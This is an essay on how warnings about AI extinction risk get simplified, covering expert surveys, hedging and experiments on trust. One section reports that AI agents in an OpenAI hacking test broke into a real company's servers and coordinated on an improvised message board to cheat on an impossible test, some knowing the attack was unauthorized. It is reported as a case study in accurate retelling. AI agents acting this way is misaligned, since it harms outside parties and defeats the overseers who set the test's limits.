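# Simplified and Unqualified Warnings About AI Risk: How They Are Written, Received, Justified and Tested

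## What is in dispute when an AI warning leaves out its qualifications

Since 2023, a growing number of scientists, company heads and campaigners have warned the public that advanced AI could cause human extinction or leave people permanently without control over their own future. The warning rests on a long argument about systems that do not exist yet, and the people who give it disagree about how likely the outcome is. Critics call them "doomers", though many would rather be known as advocates for AI safety, as Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* notes. Anyone who presents the warning to people outside the field has to decide how much of the argument and the disagreement to include. A qualified message includes at least one of the claim's probability, its conditions, its time limits or the disagreement around it, while an unqualified message includes none of these. Advocates and their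 critics dispute which kind of message serves an audience better, and whether unqualified messages are honest.

The best-known short warning is a single sentence that many prominent AI scientists signed in May 2023. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, quotes it: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability, and estimates vary enormously. Field contrasts the 99% given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with the view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that the chance is effectively zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating such an estimate, known in the field as p(doom). Each figure is one person's judgement about how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to control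 and how well governments will cope. The meaning of "doom" also varies, from extinction to permanent loss of power to the collapse of civilization.

### One warning in four versions

A writer can put the same warning in at least four ways:

- The flat version: "Superintelligent AI will kill everyone."
- The hedged version: "Superintelligent AI could kill everyone."
- The numeric version: "I put the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at 10%."
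- The disagreement version: "Researchers' estimates of the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone run from under 1% to over 90%."

Superintelligent AI here means a system that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. The hedged version expresses uncertainty in words, the numeric version expresses it in numbers, and the disagreement version presents it as a split among experts, or consensus uncertainty. People do give warnings in these ways. In September 2026 a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic wrote that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as quoted in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. A senior colleague put the odds at over 10%.

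The four versions assert different things. Anyone who puts the chance above zero can sincerely use the hedged version, with "could", whether their estimate is 1% or 95%. The numeric version reports one person's judgement, and as worded above it still lacks a date. The disagreement version describes what researchers think, and a speaker can use it without revealing their own view. Its range also doesn't show where most estimates lie. In the 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median answer from AI researchers was 5%, and according to Field, roughly 40% of respondents gave a catastrophic outcome more than a 10% chance.

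An unqualified warning distorts the speaker's view more when the speaker thinks the outcome is less likely. Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%, leaves out almost no doubt when he says "will". Someone who puts it at 10% and says "will" is claiming certainty about something they think probably won't happen.

### Simplification, missing qualifications and alarm

Complaints about "dumbing down" and "scaremongering" tend to combine three choices that a writer can make separately. Simplification means leaving out detail to make a claim easier to understand. Removing the qualifications means stating the claim flatly. Alarm is the fear that the content and tone arouse.

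The disclaimer that AI can make mistakes is simple enough for a child to understand, but it keeps the qualifier "can" and does not alarm people.

A claim can be unqualified without being simple or frightening. Field asked experts to rate the statement "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs", which is technical in vocabulary and cool in tone. Only 51% of the experts agreed, a split that the word "will" leaves out. Reassuring claims can be just as unqualified. Field also asked about the statement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 35% agreed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, titled a 2026 article *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, which gives a date but no probability.

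A warning can be heavily qualified and still be alarming. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, who expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend). In that case, he adds, "most people could die". His warning contains two conditions, an "I expect" and a "could", and it is still terrifying to read. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) reports a similar example from Anthropic, which conceded in a dry regulatory filing that its products "may pose" existential risks to humanity.

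Most real messages are mixtures, and some are hard to sort. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's thesis, which Lawfare quotes in full, is limited to superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. The title leaves out both conditions and keeps only the "if". Both the thesis and the title say that everyone dies once their conditions are met, and neither gives a probability. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that "the situation is not hopeless". Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site, highlights this remark, which no reader could guess from the cover.

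The British nonprofit ControlAI used the video title "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The "could" qualifies only the remedy, and the danger is stated as a given. The group makes such videos with established YouTube creators to reach more people. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), all the videos on ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. The creators brought their own audiences, so these figures are not evidence that simple titles attract viewers.

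### Belief in the claim and trust in the speaker

Source trust is the audience's judgement of a speaker, as distinct from its belief in any one claim. It has three parts: competence (whether the speaker knows the subject), honesty (whether the speaker says what they really think) and goodwill (whether the speaker has the audience's interests at heart). A listener can grant one and refuse another. The technology newsletter Big Technology grants honesty but not competence in an article that accepts that many people in Silicon Valley earnestly fear AI, but dismisses their percentages as guesswork that only looks like mathematics. Other critics doubt the motives of AI companies that warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development. They hear hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) puts it, even though the companies see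 new models weeks before anyone else does. An audience can also judge a speaker competent on one topic but not on another in the same speech. Marcus accepts the departing Anthropic researcher as a witness to what his colleagues believe, but holds that some of his other claims fall outside the researcher's expertise.

Concern and trust can move in opposite directions. If a company's own scientist gives the warning without qualifications, a listener may become both more afraid of AI and more suspicious of the company building it. When a speaker mentions that experts disagree, the listener may admire the speaker's candor but also learn for the first time that some experts see almost no danger, so trust rises while concern falls. The size of a warning's audience is a poor guide to either concern or trust. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observes that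 the huge audience for one warning does not make it more credible than similar ones that few people saw.

Some experimental evidence from outside AI suggests that a change in wording can make a conclusion seem more credible but less important. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared scientific conclusions in three forms: a flat general statement, the same finding in the past tense, and a version with hedges such as "might". Readers rated the past-tense form slightly more credible than the flat one, but much less widely applicable and slightly less important. They rated the hedged form lower than the flat one on all three measures. These were ratings of conclusions, though, and a reader can doubt a conclusion without thinking less of the person who drew it.

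Trust in a speaker is also different from trust in a machine. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes" (2026)* is an experiment on warnings about health advice from AI systems. Its preregistered hypotheses (recorded before the data came in) were that explaining the risks would lower people's trust in the AI and raise their confidence in deciding when to rely on it. Lower trust in the AI can be a sign that such a warning worked, while an advocate who loses the audience's trust is worse off.

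### Message experiments and effect sizes

In a message experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different messages, or to no message, and compare their answers or actions. To test the four versions above, a researcher might recruit 2,500 people and randomly divide them into five groups of 500. Four groups read one version each and the fifth reads nothing about AI. Everyone then answers the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups much alike in age, politics and prior worry at the start, so a clear difference in their answers most likely comes from the wording.

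*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)* shows the limits of a study without random assignment. Organizers surveyed the audience of a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, once before and once after. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. People with little prior familiarity moved most, with 60% raising their estimates and none lowering them. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and a fifth lowered them. The event probably did change minds, but the surveys can't show how much the bluntness of the message contributed, because the attendees had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and the programme combined a talk, a conversation and audience questions.

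Field randomly assigned each of his experts one of four texts. Three were warnings, and the fourth, the baseline, was a WIRED article that mentions neither extinction nor human-level AI. The experts rated the same nine statements before and after reading. The study can compare whole texts, but it cannot isolate the effect of a missing qualification because the texts also differed in author, age, style and argument. With 111 participants, each text had fewer than thirty readers, too few to reliably detect anything but a large difference.

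The usual measure of how large a difference is goes by the letter d. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, which expresses how widely individual answers spread around the average:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Suppose people rate their concern about AI from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25. Readers of the flat version average 55 and readers of the hedged version average 50. Then d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, is 5/25, or 0.2. By convention, psychologists call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means about 58% of the flat version's readers are more concerned than the average reader of the hedged version, compared with 50% if there were no effect. A small d can still matter if the message reaches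 millions of people, but it means most readers would have answered much the same either way.

Size is a separate matter from statistical significance. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the wording had no effect. The credibility advantage of the past tense in *Generics in science communication* had a p-value of 0.009, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Yet the estimated advantage was only 0.05, against a loss of 0.36 in how widely readers thought the finding applied. (Both figures are regression coefficients, the estimated shift in a rating when the wording changes, and nobody should read them as values of d.)

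What the researcher measured also matters. In *Lost Before Translation (2026)*, people read texts about artificial sweeteners, either in the original or as retold through a long chain of AI systems. Readers found the retold texts more credible but did not clearly show stronger intentions to act. An experiment that finds higher belief in an AI warning therefore doesn't establish whether people will act on it, for example by writing to a legislator.

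### The two main positions

Those who favour unqualified messages think that the danger is basically simple and that qualifications obscure it. One researcher puts the risk at 25% and another at 90%, but both think it reckless to go ahead. If they spend their time with an audience discussing the gap, the audience learns only that experts are unsure. As Axios remarks, almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten risk from a plane or a drug, so the practical conclusion does not depend on the exact number. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares urges people to say what they believe. He directs much of his criticism at softening, which means replacing the danger one believes in with a milder one that seems more acceptable.

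If one chance in ten is already intolerable, a speaker who believes in those odds can state them instead of saying "will". To justify "will", a defender of flat claims must also argue that audiences hear "10%" as "probably fine", or "could" as "won't". There is little evidence for this psychological claim. Van der Bles, van der Linden and Freeman, in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, reviewed research from many fields and found that communicators often don't mention uncertainty because they fear how the audience will react. The limited research on actual reactions suggests that admitting uncertainty does not necessarily do harm, though the effects vary by person and format.

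Others think that unqualified warnings damage the credibility that the speaker, and other people, will need later. Someone who hears such a warning may later read, in The Korea Times for instance, that extinction is far from an expert consensus, and conclude that the speaker was hiding something. Including a date makes this problem worse. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, explains that predicting dangerous capabilities by 2030 does not establish that they will be deployed, that safeguards will be defeated and that everyone will die by then, since each step requires a further argument. Unqualified warnings may also harm people who never made them. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, complains that "doomsday noise" has drowned out many calmer predictions.

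This position also has gaps. Marcus asserts that other speakers are damaged but does not measure the damage. An unqualified claim with no date cannot visibly fail on a particular day, so it may hurt credibility less than a dated one. Adding qualifications does not prevent criticism either, since Big Technology criticizes the numeric version for false precision. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much a qualification reduces concern, how much it increases trust, and how long either effect lasts, all of which researchers could measure with an experiment or field records.

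### Audiences with different needs

The answer may differ by audience. Members of the public have little time for the subject and judge a warning against their own experience of AI, which for many is a chatbot that works like a cleverer search engine. They need to know how worried to be and whether anything can be done, and a short message suits them. Legislators have to defend their votes. A sentence they can repeat is useful to them, but opponents will cite experts who disagree, and a legislator who has heard only the unqualified warning will have no reply ready.

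Officials who write and enforce rules need the conditions most of all: which capability the warning concerns, which kind of system would have it, and which test could detect it. None of the four versions includes these details. Davila Montenegro's standard, that a credible forecast should state its assumptions and which observations would change it, comes close to what an official would ask for.

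Journalists pass warnings on to the public, so they need wording that stays accurate when quoted and a way to distinguish what the speaker can know from what they can't. Marcus thinks the media too rarely make that distinction, and Prospect found remarkably little questioning of where the warnings of 2026 came from. Hedges are easily lost when warnings are repeated. Davila Montenegro worries that others repeat a "could" as a deadline, and *Lost Before Translation* found that hedged text grew more assertive as AI systems retold it.

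A version of a warning written for one audience may reach another. According to Axios, a 10% estimate can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. When such an estimate reached the public in 2026, people took it as a safety alarm.

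## Reducing the evidence to a short claim, and what is lost

Before shortening a claim, a writer can check what each missing piece does to its meaning. The check takes four steps:

1. Write the claim out in full, with its population (whose view it is, or who answered), the exact wording of the question or statement, the probability, the condition and the date.
2. Cut one element.
3. Ask whether an ordinary reader would now believe something that the people behind the claim would deny.
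4. If so, put the element back or find a shorter way to say it. If not, leave it out and cut the next one.

A writer can usually cut most of the detail from a claim without harm, and can find out which elements have to stay by removing them one at a time.

According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70% in September 2026, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Leaving out the three-year limit makes the claim weaker but still true, since anyone who gives 70% for three years must give at least 70% for all time. Leaving out the condition turns it into a forecast that holds whatever governments do, which isn't what Williams said. This also hurts the advocate, because the condition is the part that an audience could change.

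Retellings can also shorten a forecast's time frame. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave a figure of more than 10% for the next decade, which in September 2026 meant until about 2036. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the right period in its text, but the summary above it gives "this decade". The article also quotes a warning from Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, that named "the end of the decade". The summary in effect combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's date into a forecast that neither man made.

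Shortening a claim can also change the outcome it describes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a figure of 10–25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a list of estimates of the chance of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence. The list notes that his figure includes intentional misuse. But Amodei was talking about something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean that everyone dies.

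### Where "half of AI researchers" comes from

Advocates often say that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. The claim comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. In the summer of 2022, the group contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, in 2021. It received 738 replies, some partial, for a response rate of 17%. Journalists and commentators cited the survey in The New York Times, The Economist, Bloomberg and Vox in 2023.

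The "half" is 48% rounded up, from a question that was not specifically about extinction. AI Impacts asked people to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. It then asked them to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 48% put at least 10% on the worst outcome. The median was 5%, and a quarter of respondents put it at zero. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports 559 answers to this question.

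The full claim is that 48% of the 559 machine learning researchers who answered in mid-2022 gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad long-run effect on humanity, such as human extinction, if machines come to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

A short version of the claim can safely say "about half" instead of 48% and omit the exact number of answers, which few readers would miss. It is harder to leave out the condition that respondents had to suppose such machines will exist. Someone who doubts that anyone will ever build them could still put 20% on the worst outcome, and a reader of the shortened claim would think that person expects a one-in-five chance of disaster.

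Replacing "extremely bad, for example human extinction" with "human extinction" also changes the claim. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, explains that in retrospect it seemed unclear how bad an outcome the old category described, so she added two explicit questions. The first was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or an equally lasting and severe loss of power for humanity, and the median answer was 5%. The second was how likely this outcome is to result from people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%.

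A median of 10% means that at least half of the respondents gave 10% or more. So the popular claim is close to what the survey found about loss of control, if "extinction" also covers permanent disempowerment. But only 162 people answered that question, fewer than 4% of those contacted. A writer who pairs the claim with "a survey of 738 researchers" gives the wrong sample size.

The worst way to shorten the claim is to drop the 10% probability. "Half of AI researchers believe AI will wipe us out" misrepresents people who see a modest chance of disaster as people who expect it. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so it is common in the field to be optimistic on balance and also worried about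 extinction.

### The figures from 2023 and 2024

The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants from six publication venues. AI Impacts gave everyone the general question about long-run outcomes, and gave each person one of three questions about extinction. Grace and colleagues report these results:

| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
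| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The means were higher than the medians because a minority gave very large numbers. The preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports means of 9% on the general question, 16.2% on the extinction question and 19.4% on the loss-of-control question. Answers to the extinction question ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

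On the question that originally produced "half", the share had fallen from 48% to 38%. Anyone who kept saying "half" could still cite the loss-of-control question. Depending on the question wording they choose, a writer can honestly report a figure as low as 38% or as high as 51% from this survey, so there is good reason to give the range or name the question. AI Impacts itself wrote on social media, in a summary that DailyAI reproduces, that "about a third to a half give over 10%" across four questions.

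"Over" is a small slip there and should be "at least". The paper also uses both "greater than 10%" and "at least 10%". The difference matters because people like round numbers, so many respondents probably answered exactly 10%. The median answer to the loss-of-control question was exactly 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% had answered more than 10%.

The loss-of-control question got the higher answers, which is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that the difference might be noise, or that a more specific story feels more probable. The same gap in medians appeared in 2023 with far more respondents, so noise alone looks like a weaker explanation.

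AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, the group sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake. On the extinction question, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Of the 1,489 answers across all three extinction wordings, 51% were at least 10% and 26% were at least 25%.

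"Half" is therefore better supported now than when people began to say it. The median answer to the extinction question rose from 5% to 10%, but it would be misleading to say that researchers now see the risk as twice as high. So many answers are round numbers that the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as more than half of respondents answer at least 10%. That share rose from about 47% in 2023, weighting the three wordings of the extinction question by their number of answers, to 51% a year later. The mean rose by only two points.

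### Who answered

The word "researchers" doesn't show that some of the people invited didn't reply and that other experts were never asked. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions for the 2023 survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods responds that the group obscured the topic in its invitation, paid participants and sent many reminders. Grace and colleagues also found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. These precautions make a heavy skew less likely, but someone could still open the survey, dislike its premise and leave, as Dietterich did.

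Other samples give very different numbers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting study of 59 specialists from AI and other risk fields and 88 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. The AI experts' median for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 50.5% among the audience at the Harvard event before the talk, on a question adapted from AI Impacts. The wording and year differed somewhat, but the audience was also self-selected.

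Interviews have the same problem. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published videos of twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies talking about extinction. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, reports that the organisers admitted they had found people through their contacts and that safety staff were overrepresented. "Insiders at the top labs fear extinction" is true of the people in the videos, but a reader would take it to describe the labs as a whole.

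### Which short versions are accurate

- "According to over 1,500 AI researchers, there is a 5% chance of extinction." This is roughly how BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* put the 2023 result. It is wrong, because it turns the middle of a very wide range into a joint verdict.
- "Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction." This is close for the 2024 answers, but it leaves out the alternative outcome, permanent disempowerment, and the fact that nine in ten of those invited did not reply.
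- "Most respondents saw at least a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome." TIME (2024) summarised the 2023 survey in nearly these words, and it is accurate.
- "Half the AI researchers who answered a 2024 survey saw at least a one-in-ten chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it." This is accurate too, and short enough to say aloud.

The last version leaves out the conferences, the mean, the exact response rate and the people who answered zero. A reader who learned these details might give the figure less weight, but would not feel deceived. The phrase "who answered a 2024 survey" is worth keeping partly for its date, because a reader told of "a new 2026 survey" would assume that the researchers answered after seeing the events of 2026.

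### "AI escaped and attacked a company"

The same procedure works on events. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The claim "AI escaped and attacked a company" has a basis in fact, because OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and they got onto it anyway. But the claim leaves out the setting, the number of agents and the apparent motive.

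OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) explained on July 21 that it had reduced the models' refusals for this purpose and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. A reader who isn't told this may picture an everyday chatbot committing a crime during ordinary use. "Escaped" may also suggest that the system is still at large, but OpenAI says it deactivated the main model, an internal prototype that it never intended to release.

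Saying "it was only a test" can mislead in the other direction, by playing the story down, because the servers and the stolen credentials were real. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), published in TIME, calls the breach serious and its immediate consequences limited, and a fair short version leaves room for both judgements. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026) explained in two sentences that people had asked the AI to demonstrate its hacking in a controlled environment, but had not authorised it to steal credentials or get into another company's systems.

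Early reports described a single agent. The Daily Beast's *Rogue AI Escapes Human Control Just Like We Feared* referred to "a rogue AI agent", and The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) said that OpenAI's technology "has a mind of its own". In August, investigators from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. According to the report, roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an improvised message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents sometimes got in one another's way. It is therefore wrong to describe the attack as the work of one mind with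 one plan, though hundreds of cooperating agents may frighten people more.

The investigators found behavior closer to cheating on an exam than to the hostility that "attacked" suggests. Many of the agents had tasks that were, by mistake, impossible to solve, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI's August account puts more weight on agents looking up solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, lists both reasons and calls learning about the scorer the most common. A short version can avoid this difference by using the phrase "to cheat on the test", which is true on either account.

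Mild retellings also fail the check. On July 29, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. But in reasoning that OpenAI later published, an agent remarked that the group was attacking a third party and that this was "arguably unauthorized". METR also describes agents that recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway.

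The short claim "independent investigators established what happened" also omits the limits of the review. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked for a review of July 7 to 13 only. METR gives a slightly longer official window, starting June 26, but almost everything it read dates from July 7 or later. The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems fell outside the review. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* is written for a general audience and includes that limit, the test setting and the numbers, so a popular retelling doesn't have to drop them.

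A version that passes the check could be: "In July 2026, about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into a real company's servers, apparently to cheat on the test. Nobody had told them to." It is longer than "AI escaped and attacked a company" but arguably a better warning, because the agents were pursuing a test score and needed no malice to do damage.

### The Statement on AI Risk

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk in May 2023. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that over 350 AI experts and public figures signed it. The statement treats the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war.

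People with very different estimates of the risk could sign the sentence because it gives no probability. It states what the world should do and presupposes only that there is some risk and that people can reduce it. A scientist who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 50% can both sign, because both may think the danger deserves as much attention as a pandemic. Someone who sees practically no risk, as LeCun does, could hardly sign it sincerely. If the drafters had added "a 10% risk", they would have lost everyone whose estimate was clearly different and everyone who thinks no estimate is possible. Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, signed it. In 2026, International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* collected warnings from him and four other prominent people, and remarked that they "do not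 agree on the odds".

Readers may infer more than the sentence states, such as that the signatories think extinction is likely, or about as probable as another pandemic. "Alongside" compares only priorities, and a very unlikely disaster can deserve a high priority if it would kill everyone. Readers may also take the list of names as the view of the whole field, but the list doesn't show how many people read the statement and declined to sign. The AI Impacts surveys at least count the respondents who answered zero. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists that Grace and colleagues cite, only 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war.

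The third step of the procedure is harder to apply to a joint statement, because some signatories would deny these inferences and others would accept them. If the most sceptical signatory would object to what readers take away, the writer should add a clause such as "though they disagree about how likely it is". The writer can't tell from the wording alone which inference readers draw, but can easily show the sentence to a few people and ask what odds they think the signatories would give.

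### Common cuts and the false beliefs they produce

| What the writer cuts | Example | What readers may wrongly believe | A short repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | "A 70% chance of extinction within three years" | The risk is that high whatever governments do | "unless governments act" |
| Date | "A 50% chance", quoted beside a ten-year estimate | Both speakers mean the same ten years | "he gave no date" |
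| Sample | "Half of AI researchers think" | The whole field answered | "half of those who answered a survey" |
| Test setting | "AI escaped and attacked a company" | An everyday product did this during normal use | "in a hacking test" |
| Disagreement | "Researchers say there is a 5% chance" | Researchers agree on a figure | "answers ran from 0% to 100%" |
| Alternative outcome | "A 10% chance of extinction" | The whole 10% is the chance that everyone dies | "or permanent disempowerment" |

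## Wording the uncertainty: what hedges do to belief and trust

Since the 1990s, experiments with official statistics, health news and climate forecasts have tested whether admitting doubt makes people trust a speaker less. The results depend heavily on how the doubt is expressed.

### Ranges and vague admissions

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 participants, four conducted online and the fifth on the BBC News website.

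In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The rest saw the figure with a note that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

The researchers call this sentence verbal uncertainty, though a plainer name is "vague admission". It differs from the verbal hedge in "AI could kill everyone" because it comments on a number the reader has already seen, and it gives little idea how far off that number might be.

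Trust in the number, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague admission. The small drop for the range was not statistically significant. Trust in the writers of the report averaged 4.55 for the figure alone and 4.58 with the range, so the range did not lower it. With the vague admission, it fell to 4.19 (d = 0.28).

The second experiment, with 877 people, tested whether the amount of doubt matters. The researchers halved or doubled the range, and changed "somewhat higher or lower" to "slightly" or "a lot". These changes had no significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed, perhaps because readers who don't know how precise unemployment figures usually are can't tell whether a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 is wide.

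The third experiment tested seven wordings in a mock news article on 1,200 readers. The word "estimated" had no effect; readers thought "an estimated 116,000" was as certain as "116,000". A range lowered trust in the number when given instead of the central figure, but not when given after it.

For the fourth experiment, the researchers chose immigration, which divides the British public, and recruited a nationally representative sample of 1,050 people. Those with negative views of immigration trusted the figures and the civil servants less, but they reacted to the admission of uncertainty much as everyone else did. This suggests that hostile readers don't necessarily seize on a stated doubt, which is mildly encouraging for a subject as contested as AI.

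Pooling the four online experiments gives these effects, each a value of d compared with the figure alone:

| Wording added to the figure | How uncertain the number seems | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A vague admission | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The −0.03 is indistinguishable from zero. The other effects are statistically significant, but even the largest loss of trust in the source is small by the usual convention.

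On October 15, 2019, the researchers repeated the test on a live BBC News article about the UK unemployment rate. Some of the 1,531 participants read that the rate had risen to 3.9%, some that it had risen to "an estimated 3.9%", and some also saw the range, between 3.7% and 4.1%. The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain (d = 0.19) but did not significantly change trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. The participants were volunteers, about three-quarters of them men and about three-quarters with a degree, so they were not typical of the public.

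Admitting uncertainty did not raise trust in any of the five experiments, so people writing warnings shouldn't expect it to. A fall in trust in the number isn't always bad, because people who learn that a figure is less certain than they thought should rely on it less. Speakers do have reason to fear losing people's trust in the source, but giving a range barely reduced that trust.

### Twelve countries and a forecast

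Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, ran the test with 10,519 people in twelve countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the virus needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and others saw a vague statement that the figure was uncertain.

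The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vague admission lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the people by 0.12. Reactions varied little between countries, although the range lowered trust in the number more in South Korea than elsewhere.

A further study by the same team, with 2,309 people in the UK, comes closer to a warning because half of the participants read a forecast. It was for an average of about 591 deaths a day in the coming week, and some participants also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. The other half read about deaths in the past week. When the text had no vague admission of uncertainty, participants found the forecast more uncertain than the past figure but trusted its source just as much. No wording lowered trust in the source in either group, but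 the vague admission again lowered trust in the number.

Kerr and colleagues therefore advise communicators to quantify their uncertainty where they can. But their forecast was for only one week ahead, and anyone could soon compare it with the actual number of deaths.

### Why disagreement among experts does worse

A warning about AI often involves a kind of uncertainty that these experiments did not test. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, sorted 48 publications, containing 68 experiments, by the kind of uncertainty that people read about:

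- Technical uncertainty is a range, a margin of error or a probability. "I put the chance of extinction from AI at 10%" belongs here.
- Deficient uncertainty is a known gap in knowledge, such as "nobody yet knows how to check what goals an AI system has learned".
- Scientific uncertainty is the general reminder that later findings may overturn what scientists now believe.
- Consensus uncertainty is disagreement among experts or in the evidence, as in "researchers are split on whether AI could cause extinction".

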